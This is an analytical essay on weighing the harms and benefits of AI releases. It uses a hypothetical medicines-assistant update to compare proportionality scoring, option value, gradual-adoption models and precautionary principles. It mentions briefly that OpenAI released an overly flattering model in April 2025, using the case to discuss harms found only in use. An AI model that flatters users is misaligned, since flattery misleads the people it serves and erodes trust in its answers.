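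The Council of Europe has since adopted its own version, the HUDERIA methodology, which its AI committee approved in November 2024 and which is not legally binding. *HUDERIA* builds on scale, scope, probability and reversibility, so it keeps all the UN criteria. *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025) adds that the more detailed resources for the preliminary analysis use structured questions. The points and bands above come from the 2021 proposal, and a company that uses them should not present them as the Council of Europe's official method.

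The table shows what each method makes of the kidney damage.

| Method | Treatment of the doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alexy, three grades | Halves the harm | 0.5, so the release passes |
| Alexy, nine grades, with a very serious harm and a less serious benefit | Halves the harm | 2, so the release fails |
| Alexy, with full reliability for a credible irreversible harm | None | 1, a tie |
| Novelli and colleagues, applied to withholding the update | None | 1, so withholding is proportionate |
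| UN criteria | Secondary | High priority, but no verdict |
| Leslie and colleagues | 2 points out of 4 for likelihood | 8, very high risk |

If the company can choose the method after seeing these results, it can justify either decision, so it should fix the method, the grades and the rule for ties before anyone scores the update. It could also run a second method as a check. If the two disagree, the scores don't settle the decision, and keeping the choice open until more evidence arrives may be quite valuable.

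### Arithmetic with grades

A more basic objection is that grades show only an order. "Serious" is worse than "moderate", but nobody has measured how much worse. Numbers assigned to such grades are called ordinal, and adding or multiplying them can produce results that depend on which numbers were chosen rather than on the facts.

In Alexy's simplest formula, which has only the two intensities, the score is above 1 whenever the harm has the higher grade, whatever numbers stand for the grades. Once reliability is included, the choice of numbers can change the result. For example, suppose a serious but only plausible harm is weighed against a moderate, certain benefit. If light, moderate and serious are worth 1, 2 and 4, the score is (4 × 1/2) ÷ 2 = 1, a tie. With 1, 2 and 3 the score would be 0.75 and the release would pass, while with 1, 3 and 9 it would be 1.5 and the release would fail.

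Alexy uses values that double because he thinks the protection of a right should grow faster than the burden on it. His example is a life sentence for dropping a cigar stub in the street. On the nine-grade scale, the offender's freedom outweighs the reason for punishment by 256 to 1, while steps of equal size would give a difference of only 8. This supports values that grow quickly, but hardly the exact values 1, 2 and 4. Alexy also concedes that grades are not really numbers and that the formula still rests on judgments. Riehm goes further, arguing that the scale is opaque and that the method breaks rules of arithmetic. *Una vez más* contends that the laws of balancing only mark the limits of a decision-maker's discretion, so ranking the options within those limits, as the formula does, is a mistake. On that view, a passing score would mean that the company may release the update, but would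 not show that it should.

The additive score has the same weakness. A catastrophic but unlikely harm to 5,000 people gets 4 points for severity, 0.5 for the number of people and 1 for likelihood, a total of 5.5. A minor harm that is very likely to affect the same number gets 1 + 0.5 + 4, which is also 5.5. If the table gave 5 points for catastrophic harm, the first would move from moderate to high risk without any change in the danger. Leslie and colleagues cite several critics of such scales, but defend addition by arguing that the categories are roughly logarithmic. If each step multiplies the underlying quantity, adding points amounts to multiplying quantities. That holds for the number of people, but is harder to believe for words like "possible" and "likely".

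The company could weigh harms against benefits without using numbers. *Proportionality Study* (Chung and Crafer, 2025), draft guidance from the charity ForHumanity, asks an organisation's ethics committee to weigh the benefits against the severity, likelihood and detectability of the harms, then decide in words whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Detectability is a useful addition that the other methods leave out. But a committee that writes only prose can easily drift towards the answer it wants. Scoring at least forces the committee to state which judgment its decision depends on, so an outsider can change that judgment and see how the result changes.

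### Values without a common measure

Some critics raise a more basic objection, that there is no common unit for privacy and health, or for free speech and an officer's dignity. Alexy answers that judges compare how important each is under the constitution rather than comparing them directly, and that a shared point of view and a rough scale are enough for this. Novelli and colleagues simply assume that values are comparable, but they cite the economist Amartya Sen for the view that people can decide rationally even when values are not comparable.

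A company has no constitution to provide the shared point of view, so if its safety and sales teams grade the same harm differently, neither can appeal to a text that binds both. The company could adopt one in advance, such as the list of rights in a human rights treaty, but this would settle fewer disagreements than a constitution that courts have interpreted for decades.

Most of the medicines update's benefits and harms concern health, so the company can compare them directly. For example, it can compare the number of hospital admissions avoided with the number caused. It should make all such comparisons first, then list any remaining effects, such as a patient's loss of privacy, separately and explain how it weighed them. A single total would hide that weighing, which is the judgment outsiders are most likely to dispute.

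### Benefits and harms that fall on different people

All of these scores can also hide harm to a minority of users. The update would meet its target, the predicted rise in correct answers from 80% to 90%, even if the rate rose to 92% for nine tenths of users and fell to 72% for the remaining tenth, who might be people writing in a language with little training data.

The company should score each affected group separately. Leslie and colleagues have project teams ask how differences in power could affect who benefits and who bears the risks. Chung and Crafer raise a similar question about facial recognition in parks, asking whether particular communities bear more than their share of the crime, the surveillance or both.

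It seems more reasonable to ask whether anyone can tell in advance who will be worse off than to require that nobody be worse off, which would forbid most vaccines. If the kidney damage could affect any user, all users face the same risk, and many would accept it because the update also protects them from other errors. If it affects only people who take a certain transplant medicine, the company would be harming them to protect other patients. The company could avoid this by keeping the old version for questions about that medicine, so the decision returns to the necessity step.

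Chung and Crafer suggest telling users about the remaining risk so they can decide whether to accept it. This is fair to an adult who asks about her own prescription and understands the warning, but it doesn't help a child whose father asks the assistant how much medicine to give her.

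## Whether to wait, test longer or learn from release

The company could investigate the unconfirmed kidney damage for another three months before deciding on the medicines update. Waiting is worthwhile only if the company is likely to learn something, and patients go without the better answers in the meantime.

### What is gained by keeping a choice open

Economists first studied this problem with land. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. The average leaves out the chance to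 decide later with better information, which the planner loses by building now. Economists call the gain from keeping that choice open "option value".

Suppose the company measures both benefits and harms in hospital admissions (the figures here are invented). If the update is safe, it will prevent 400 admissions before a better version replaces it, 80 of them in the first three months. If it damages kidneys, it will cause 600 more admissions than it prevents, and rolling it back will not heal those patients. The company thinks there is a 20% chance that the update damages kidneys. Releasing it now prevents 0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 600 = 200 admissions on average, so the release passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

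Suppose that three months of testing would settle whether the update is harmful. If the update is safe, the company releases it late and prevents 320 admissions. If it is harmful, the company drops it and it causes none. Waiting therefore prevents 0.8 × 320 = 256 admissions on average, 56 more than releasing now. On average, the delay allows 64 admissions that the update would have prevented in the first three months (0.8 × 80), but avoids 120 that a harmful update would have caused (0.2 × 600).

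Option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense is the 120, which is what the information is worth to a company that has waited for it. Finance writers use the same term for something closer to the net gain of 56. The OECD calls the double usage confusing, and Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) discusses how the two ideas are related. The net gain is the relevant number for a release decision.

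Waiting is the better choice in this example only because the harm is irreversible. If a rollback could fully reverse the harm to patients, releasing now would prevent 320 admissions on average, and testing first would waste three months.

Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on how reliably the tests would catch the kidney damage. If they miss it, the company waits three months and then releases a harmful update anyway. With these figures, waiting is better than releasing only if the tests would catch the damage at least 53% of the time. If they can't catch it at all, the company loses the 64 admissions and gains nothing.

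### When waiting closes options

Delay can close options as well as preserve them. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out that delaying an action often reduces its total benefits and sometimes means missing the only good moment for it. According to the post, delay can be better than acting now only if one expects to make a better-informed decision later or expects the action to become more beneficial.

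Timing could easily reverse the result for the medicines update. Suppose a bad flu season is about to start, and 240 of the 400 preventable admissions would occur in the next three months. Waiting would then prevent 0.8 × 160 = 128 admissions on average, compared with 200 for releasing now.

A delay can also remove the choice. If a group of clinics has to pick an assistant this month and sign a five-year contract, and a company waits three months to release its own, the clinics will already have chosen another, perhaps one that gives worse answers about medicines. Before it decides to wait, the company should therefore write down what it expects to learn, by when, and which result would change its decision, because if it can't name such a result, waiting only postpones the release.

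### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, many sectors use an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may also turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens while a sector is using the new technology, the sector has a probability η of being unable to switch back, in which case the damage continues indefinitely.

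Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Society gives it a probability μ (mu), and if there is going to be one, it arrives at a rate λ (lambda) per year. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely:

*change in μ per year = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)*

In their baseline, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. The chance that it would stay hidden for 20 years is about 37%. After 20 quiet years, the probability of a disaster is therefore 0.2 × 0.37 ÷ (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8), or about 8%. After 40 quiet years it is about 3%. (Whether silence deserves this much trust when the system is a learned one is a separate problem.)

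A sector should adopt the new technology before any disaster if this condition holds:

*extra output this year > μ × λ × η × loss from being unable to switch back*

If a sector produces 100 a year with the old technology and 130 with the new one, switching adds 30 a year. In this example, a disaster would cause damage worth twice the new technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman value the loss by adding up the losses in all future years, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate of 4% and growth of 2% in the old technology's output, the old output that the sector gives up is worth 100 ÷ (0.04 − 0.02) = 5,000. The new technology's output grows at 2.6%, and the damage exceeds that output by 130 a year at first, so this part of the loss is 130 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 9,290.

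The total loss is about 14,290. The yearly chance of a disaster is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. In the baseline η is 0.5, so the expected loss is 0.5% of 14,290, or about 71 a year. This is more than the extra 30, so the sector should wait. If η were 0.1, the expected loss would be about 14 a year and the sector should adopt at once.

Sectors differ in how much damage a disaster would do there, from one to five times the new technology's output. Solving the condition for the damage at which both sides are equal gives a threshold *L*, and every sector below it should adopt. With *s* for the old technology's quality divided by the new one's, *r* for the discount rate and *g* for growth, the formula is:

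*(L − 1) ÷ (r − g_new) = (1 − s) ÷ (μλη) − s ÷ (r − g_old)*

The following figures are calculated from this formula and don't appear in the paper. Suppose again that the chance of a disaster is 20% and the new technology is already 30% better, so *s* is 100/130, or 0.77. With η at 0.5, the right-hand side is 46.2 − 38.5 = 7.7. Multiplying by 0.014 gives 0.11, so *L* is 1.11. The sectors' damage levels are spread evenly between 1 and 5, so about 3% of sectors should adopt. With η at 0.1, the right-hand side is 230.8 − 38.5 = 192.3, *L* is 3.69, and about 67% should adopt. The two cases differ only in how easily people can stop using the technology, since its danger and benefit are the same in both.

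In the paper's own baseline, both technologies start out equally good and η is 0.5. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. These are illustrations rather than forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman took the growth rates from a 2023 forecast of what automation would add to the US economy. They got the 20% by doubling the median risk of an existential catastrophe in a survey of AI experts, since they wanted to include lesser harms. (Extinction itself fits badly into a model that measures damage in lost output.)

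A company can use the same method over a much shorter period. If a flaw in the medicines update would take an average of two weeks of testing to show up, instead of 20 years, then two weeks of testing without finding one would lower the probability of a flaw from 20% to about 8%.

### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

A technology that improves faster takes 20 years longer to adopt because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. For example, an AI system that gets better at writing also gets better at writing disinformation.

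In the example with η at 0.1, growth of 3.8% would raise the second part of the loss from about 9,290 to 130 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038), or 65,000. The expected loss would rise from 14 to 70 a year, so a sector that should have adopted immediately should now wait. The benefits also grow faster, but a short delay gives up very little of a benefit that will keep growing for a long time.

Faster growth means the first sectors should adopt earlier, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. According to the formula, they should adopt after about 9 years if growth is 3.8% and after about 18 years if it is 2.6%. But by year 30, 14% of sectors use the faster-growing technology, compared with 29% for the slower-growing one.

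The result is also fragile because it depends on the growth rate of 3.8% being very close to the discount rate of 4%, so that damage in the distant future counts for almost as much as damage today. With a discount rate of 5%, the expected loss in the example falls back from 70 to 14, and the sector should adopt. The result depends just as much on the assumption that damage grows with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that if damage stays the same however good the technology gets, faster growth speeds up adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall.

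Damage grows with capability for some harms but not others. A model that gets better at finding software flaws is more dangerous if misused. A model that gets better at answering questions about medicines probably gives fewer wrong doses, so this argument for waiting is weak for most of the update's effects. It is stronger for the risk that the assistant explains how to make a poison.

Organisations that buy AI systems have a different reason to hold back when progress is fast. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy a system fully, run a limited pilot or wait. A firm that builds its work around today's model may capture only part of the improvement in later ones. Suppose a clinic that commits now would get 30% of the benefit of next year's better model, while a clinic that waits has an 80% chance of adopting that model and getting all of it. If the two are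 otherwise alike, waiting becomes more attractive as the expected benefit of next year's model grows. In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and his model covers only the firm's own profit, not harm to anyone else.

### Why firms adopt too early

A firm that decides for itself counts only the damage it will have to pay for. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, this is the only difference between what firms choose and what would be best for society, and it can be enough to reverse the decision.

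In the sector with η at 0.5, society's expected loss was 71 a year and the gain 30. If the firm would bear only half of the damage, its share would just cancel out the new technology's output, so it would lose only the 5,000 from the old technology. Its expected loss is 0.5% of that, or 25 a year. Because this is less than the gain of 30, the firm adopts the technology immediately, although society should wait.

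A tax of 46 a year on using the technology would make the firm's costs equal to society's. But the right tax differs from sector to sector, and a uniform tax can't correct the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI-generated disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. Such a platform would adopt early when it should be among the last. They suggest instead barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the probability of a disaster has fallen far enough, while the other sectors choose freely.

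The company with the medicines update has the same incentive. It gets the subscriptions and good publicity, while patients and hospitals bear most of the harm if a kidney is damaged. When it decides whether to wait, it should count all of that harm, including the part that falls on others.

### Harms that show only in use

All of this assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity, though they consider it reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. The economist Joshua Gans thinks the assumption determines the answer. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls it "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only when people use the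 system. If the company never releases its update, no one will stop phoning a pharmacist because of it, but the company also won't find out whether people would have stopped.

The value of a pause therefore depends on how much is learned during it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument for general readers, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Waiting delays the discovery of these harms as well as the benefits.

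Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a planner releases the system to a share *x* of possible users. The system brings a benefit *b* in each period, and with probability μ it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If the system is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period is *x*, so releasing it to half of possible users reveals the harm half the time. The planner then chooses how many people will use the system in the second period, whose results count a little less, by a factor δ.

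In one example, the benefit is 1, the damage is 5 and the discount factor is 0.9. Without any learning, the release is worthwhile if 1 − 5μ is positive, so the chance of harm, μ, must be below 20%.

If the planner can reverse the release, a full release is worth 1 − 5μ in the first period and reveals for certain whether the system is harmful. If it is, the planner withdraws it and the second period is worth nothing. If it isn't, the second period is worth 1, discounted to 0.9. The total is:

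*1 − 5μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ) = 1.9 − 5.9μ*

This is positive up to μ = 1.9 ÷ 5.9, or about 32%. When the chance of harm is between 20% and 32%, the planner expects to lose in the first period but accepts the loss to find out.

If the release is irreversible, the people who start using the system in the first period can't stop. Three things can happen in the second period. The system may be safe, and everyone uses it. It may be harmful without anyone having noticed, and everyone uses it anyway, at a net loss of 4. Or somebody has noticed the harm, and only the share *x* is stuck with it. The payoff is:

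*x(1 − 5μ) + 0.9 × [(1 − μ) − 4μ(1 − x) − 4μx²]*

Releasing the system to slightly more people changes this payoff at a rate of 1 − 1.4μ − 7.2μ*x*. A full release is best only if this rate is still at least zero when *x* reaches 1, which requires μ to be at most 1 ÷ 8.6, or about 12%. Above that, the best share is where the rate is zero, *x* = (1 − 1.4μ) ÷ (7.2μ). The payoff from this share falls as μ rises and reaches zero when μ is about 23%, where the best release still covers 41% of users. If μ is any higher, the planner should release nothing, because a smaller trial would miss the harm too often to justify expanding afterwards.

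| Chance of harm | Best first release without learning | With learning, reversible | With learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| 15% | Everyone | Everyone | 73% of users |
| 18% | Everyone | Everyone | 58% |
| 22% | Nobody | Everyone | 44% |
| 25% | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |
| 35% | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The formulas in Gans's draft of January 2024 give different limits from these because of two errors. The first formula has a minus sign where it should have a plus, which would raise the upper limit for a reversible release from 32% to 46%. Gans also doesn't compare a partial release with releasing nothing, which would raise the upper limit for an irreversible release from 23% to 27%. The payoffs in his proof of the first result are correct, and the errors don't change the direction of his argument. The abstract of the version published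 in *Economic Policy* in 2025 has the same conclusions as the draft.

### What changes with the way of learning

Gans sums up how the prospect of learning changes the size of the first release, compared with what a planner who can't learn would choose. A planner is optimistic if they would release the system even without learning, and pessimistic if they would not.

| | Reversible release | Irreversible release |
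|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Larger | Smaller if optimistic, larger if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Smaller if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Both papers recommend that an optimist hold back if release would be irreversible, whether the learning comes from tests or from use. They disagree most about pessimists. A pessimist should keep the system in the lab if tests can reveal the harm, but may have to release some of it to learn anything if only use can reveal the harm.

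Environmental economists had already noticed by the 1980s that the argument for preserving land can fail when developing some of it is the only way to find out what it is worth.

A company can often learn both from lab tests and from release, and it can use Gans's numbers to help it choose. Suppose the chance of harm is 20% and the release is irreversible. The best partial release goes to half the users and has a payoff of 0.18. If the company keeps the update in the lab for one period, and tests would catch the harm with probability *p*, its payoff is 0.72*p*. Testing is better if it would catch the harm more than a quarter of the time. Even fairly poor tests are worth doing first, because nobody is stuck with a harm that the company discovers in the lab. But if the release were reversible, a full release would have a payoff of 0.72, which only a perfect test could match.

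Gans probably makes small trials look worse than they are. He assumes that a trial with 1% of users has a 1% chance of revealing a harm, but the number of people in a trial matters more than their share of all users. If the update damages the kidneys of one person in 100,000, a trial with 300,000 people, or 0.3% of an assistant's 100 million users, has a 95% chance of including at least one case. With the figures above, a trial that small with a 95% chance of detection would have a payoff of 0.68, compared with 0.18 for the release to half the users.

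Somebody has to notice the case and connect it with the assistant. Kidneys fail for many reasons, so three extra patients among 300,000 would go unnoticed among the ordinary cases unless the company tracked its trial users' health and compared it with that of similar people who had the old version. Without this follow-up, a larger release may not reveal the harm either.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a rule that combines the two positions. A regulator first decides whether a system may go straight to the public or needs a limited experiment. If it needs an experiment, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see their beliefs. A developer that is sure its system is harmless might release it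 too soon even if the regulator sets the tax carefully.

### Which assumption fits which harm

The two papers disagree mostly because they focus on different harms. Gans writes that lab results carry over to the real world when the process being studied works the same way outside the lab, as with many medicines and building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the system. A company can find a system's direct effects in a lab, but not the effects that emerge once everybody has adapted to it.

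For an AI company, the case for learning in the lab rather than from release is clearest for capabilities. Pharmacists can grade the assistant's answers about doses before anyone relies on them, and experts can check whether it explains how to make a poison. The company has no good reason to wait for the public to discover that it does, and once people know how to make the poison, that knowledge can't be taken back.

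Changes in habits are the clearest case for learning from release, because nobody can test in a lab whether users will stop phoning their pharmacist over the following year, or whether a clinic will give its nurse other work. The overly flattering model that OpenAI released in April 2025 is a less clear case, since the flattery was discovered in use but a test could have found it earlier. Other harms may also seem detectable only in use because nobody has built a test for them yet.

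Choosing between waiting, testing and releasing is hard when a harm is both irreversible and visible only in use, as it could be in schools. Acemoglu and Lensman give language models in secondary schools as an example of a change that may be impossible to reverse even if it turns out to harm learning. Gans suggests that AI may discourage students by making assessment harder, but may give them new ways to learn over a longer period. A short lab study would capture the discouragement but could miss the benefit. Schools would learn little by waiting, and releasing the models to all of them at once could commit a generation of students to a harmful change. The remaining option is a limited trial in some schools, which has to run for years rather than weeks.

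How much a developer learns by waiting also depends on its size. A small developer can learn a great deal by watching what happens to its larger competitors' users, so time alone does bring it information, much as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The company with the most popular assistant can't count on this, because its own users will probably be the first to experience many of the harms. If every developer waits for the others to release first, none of them gets this information.

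Both models add up benefits and damage across everyone, regardless of who is harmed, so later users' gains can justify a loss to the first users. But a patient who suffers kidney damage in the trial doesn't benefit when the company then protects others. The company should therefore warn trial users about the risk and pay for their treatment if they are harmed.

### Making the release easier to reverse

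The company can also make a wrong choice less harmful and easier to reverse. In *The right way to regulate AI*, a commentary in the Oman Observer, Gans recommends small experiments while the damage can still be limited, along with reforms that make AI adoption more reversible. He gives social media as an example of a missed opportunity. Many people now worry that it harms children's mental health, but it is too widespread for any simple regulation to solve the problem.

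For the medicines update, this might mean asking the clinics in a trial to keep their nurse's telephone hours until it ends. The company would have to pay for this, but the benefit would be large. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, lowering the chance of being stuck from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the share of sectors that should adopt from about 3% to about 67%.

Reducing the damage raises the payoff from a full release but lowers the part that comes from learning. Suppose the company arranges quick blood tests for users who take risky combinations of medicines, which lowers the damage in Gans's model from 5 to 3. With a 20% chance of harm and a reversible release, the payoff from a full release rises from 0.72 to 1.12, but the part that comes from learning falls from 0.72 to 0.36 because there is less damage left to avoid. A company that can treat a harm better therefore has less need to hurry a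 release just to find out about it.

The table applies this reasoning to the main effects of the update.

| Effect | How the company can find it | Can anyone undo it? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a poison | Tests by experts | No | Finish the tests before any release |
| Wrong doses in common questions | Answers graded by pharmacists | Not for every patient | Test first |
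| Rare kidney damage | Tests of known combinations, then use | No | Test, then run a small trial with medical follow-up |
| A tone that users dislike | Mostly use | Yes, by a rollback | Release and watch |
| Users who stop phoning pharmacists | Use, over several months | Slowly | Run a small but long trial with surveys |
| Clinics that give the nurse other work | Use, over months or years | Less easily each month | Limit the number of clinics, and keep the nurse's hours |

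All of these effects arrive with the same update, so the whole update has to wait for the effect that takes longest to test, unless the company can separate the functions. It could, for example, release the better explanations of leaflets now and keep the old version for questions about combining medicines until the kidney tests are finished.

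## When precaution should override the balance

The medicines update could injure many people, but the company can still compare the number of patients harmed with the number helped. A few releases might cause much worse harm. Suppose another developer wants to publish the weights of a model that could help someone design a highly contagious virus. Nobody knows how likely this is, and a bad enough outbreak could leave no functioning society to learn from the mistake. The sixth step of the test is to decide whether such a threat should end the weighing, so that no benefit, however large, can justify the release.

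### The ruin argument

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) reserves the precautionary principle for ruin, a loss from which a system never recovers. The harm must be able to spread through the whole system and destroy it permanently. If both conditions hold, whoever proposes the action has to show with near certainty that it is safe. Otherwise, people can weigh harms and benefits as usual, with precaution as one consideration among others.

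One argument for letting precaution override the balance is that the size of a harm depends on how long it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so on this view it counts as an infinite loss. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. Doubt about whether an action is safe therefore counts against the action, whereas in Alexy's formula doubt about a harm reduces its weight.

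Taleb and colleagues think governments can weigh the costs and benefits of nuclear power, at least on a small scale, because an accident is local and scientists have studied the risks for decades. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control. The precautionary principle doesn't cover vaccines because their risks don't spread in this way.

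The verdict on crops shows a weakness in the argument, since an effect can spread everywhere without ruining anything. OpenAI's goblins passed from one model to the next and did no serious damage. A regulator needs some account of how the spreading effect would destroy the system, but Taleb and colleagues think it is enough to establish that global harm is possible, without working out the details.

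Treating ruin as an infinite loss also makes it hard to compare two options that could both end in ruin. A model that helps someone make a virus might also help researchers stop a natural one. If publishing and withholding the model each carry some chance of ruin, both have an infinite expected loss, and the only way to choose is to compare the probabilities, which is a form of weighing. Taleb and colleagues would answer that removing a danger is usually safer than adding a new intervention to counter it. That is a sensible presumption, but it can't settle every case.

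### Small risks that add up

The argument about repetition does not depend on losses being infinite. If each release carries an independent 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 70 releases is 0.99^70, or about 49%. Five developers could reach that total with 14 releases each. Each developer would have run a risk of about 13%, and none would have decided to take the combined risk of about 51%.

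This doesn't prove that the individual decisions were wrong. Suppose each release brings a benefit of 1 and ruin would be a loss of 50. Each release passes a cost-benefit test, because a 1% chance of ruin is an expected loss of only 0.5. The series also passes, with an expected benefit of about 50 and an expected loss of about 25. Anyone who accepts each release but rejects the series must think that 50 understates the loss from ruin, or that some risks are unacceptable however large the benefit.

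A regulator who takes the second view can limit the total risk. Keeping the chance of ruin over 70 releases below 1% requires a risk of at most 0.014% per release, or about 1 in 7,000.

The total risk depends heavily on whether the individual risks are independent. Suppose a family of models has a 10% chance of sharing a flaw, and each release of a flawed family carries a 10% chance of ruin. The first release still carries a 1% risk, but the chance of surviving all 70 releases is about 90%, because an unflawed family stays safe however often developers release it. Risks can also fall over time. If the first release carries a 1% risk and developers halve it with every later release, the total never reaches 2%. Taleb and colleagues write that anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, but this holds only if the risk doesn't shrink too quickly.

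Surviving so far is weak evidence that the risk has shrunk. Seventy releases without ruin are compatible with a risk of about 4% per release, by the calculation used earlier for clean records.

### Fat tails

Some losses have no natural upper limit. Taleb and colleagues compare body weight with wealth: no adult weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people together. Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are rare but not nearly rare enough to ignore.

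Suppose there is a 10% chance of a loss of 1, a 1% chance of a loss of 10, a 0.1% chance of a loss of 100, and so on. Each level adds 0.1 to the expected loss. An analyst who stops at a loss of 1,000 gets a total of 0.4, while one who continues to a billion gets 1.0, and the total grows without limit as more levels are added. If the probability instead fell a hundredfold at each level, the total would never exceed 0.112.

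*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) explains why an analyst who knows less should assign a higher probability to extreme losses. Suppose losses follow a bell curve around a known average. If the analyst also knows their spread, a loss five standard deviations above the average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. If she has to estimate the spread from nine past observations, the chance of a loss five estimated standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 2,700. The chance is higher, even without evidence of a new danger, because the nine observations may have varied unusually little. For a new kind of AI system, there may be no comparable observations.

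Weitzman shows that under certain conditions the expected loss becomes infinite, a result he named the "dismal theorem". Nordhaus, another climate economist, points out that these conditions include strong risk aversion as well as fat tails. Weitzman later described the infinite version as an unbelievable extreme. Capping the largest possible loss makes the expected loss finite again, but the decision may then depend on where the analyst set the cap.

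Fat tails are a reason to distrust a single expected value and to ask anyone who presents one which worst case it included, but they don't justify a ban by themselves. They also give hospitals another reason not to share one model, because a single failure could disable all of them on the same day.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. Always following it would rule out reasonable everyday risks. For example, a patient could never take a bus to the pharmacy if a crash would be worse than missing a dose.

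The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is nevertheless reasonable in a limited set of cases. He took three conditions from John Rawls and added a fourth:

1. The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. She cares relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.
4. The outcomes she is considering are realistic.

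The fourth condition deals with the standard objection that one can imagine a catastrophe following from anything, including the precaution itself. It also raises the question of who should judge whether a catastrophe is realistic. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers believed that AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey makes the concern hard to dismiss as fantasy, but it doesn't establish that any particular model could cause such a catastrophe.

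The medicines update fails the second condition. Patients care a great deal about the errors it would prevent, and the old version can lead to deaths too. Publishing the weights of the virus model comes much closer to meeting all four conditions if hosted access would keep most of the benefit, because the developer would then give up only what publication adds beyond that. Finding such an alternative in the necessity step can therefore make precaution reasonable where it otherwise wouldn't be.

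Gardiner's critics doubt that one rule can capture what people mean by caution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a set of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions better than his principle does. Gardiner's first condition makes caution depend on missing probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) instead bases caution on "risk-avoidance", which means giving worse outcomes more attention even when their probabilities are known. It also allows a decision-maker to give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else. This approach seems more useful for AI, because a regulator would hardly want to drop a limit just because somebody had established that the chance of a catastrophe was 2%.

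Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle allows several degrees of caution. The mildest version requires regulators to take the expected value of a catastrophe seriously even if the catastrophe is unlikely, since people tend to neglect such risks and politicians tend to put off paying to prevent them. The calculation should include knock-on effects, because a disaster that kills a million people may do more than a thousand times the damage of one that kills a thousand. A more cautious regulator can pay extra for safety, as people do when they buy insurance. If the expected loss is 100, she might accept a precaution that costs 150. If she can't assign probabilities at all, she may try to eliminate the worst case, but she still has to consider what this would cost.

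Sunstein differs from Taleb and colleagues on that last requirement. They think one of his critiques of precaution overlooks the difference between local harm and global ruin. They have a point about ruin, but Sunstein's condition matters because precautions can also be disastrous.

### When precaution forbids everything

A familiar objection is that strong precaution forbids both action and inaction. Withholding the medicines update might let a patient die, and releasing it might kill another. If a possible death is enough to forbid an option, the company is not allowed to withhold the update or release it.

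Taleb and colleagues reply that precaution doesn't forbid crossing the road, because one pedestrian's fatal mistake doesn't spread to everybody else. This argument covers everyday risks but not a choice between two global ones.

The philosopher Daniel Steel has a more general reply. Every version of the precautionary principle combines a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a recommended precaution. Steel requires the precaution to be consistent, meaning that the same version of the principle must not also forbid it. He also requires it to be efficient, meaning that the decision-maker should choose a consistent precaution with smaller drawbacks.

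Suppose a regulator forbids any action that could, on credible evidence, kill more than 100 million people. Experts show how releasing the virus model's weights could do this, and nobody has comparable evidence that withholding them could, so withholding is consistent with the rule. If hosted access with the dangerous functions removed gives enough protection, destroying the model would be inefficient. But if the regulator lowered the threshold to a single death, the rule would forbid both releasing and withholding many medical systems, and she would have to weigh the two options again.

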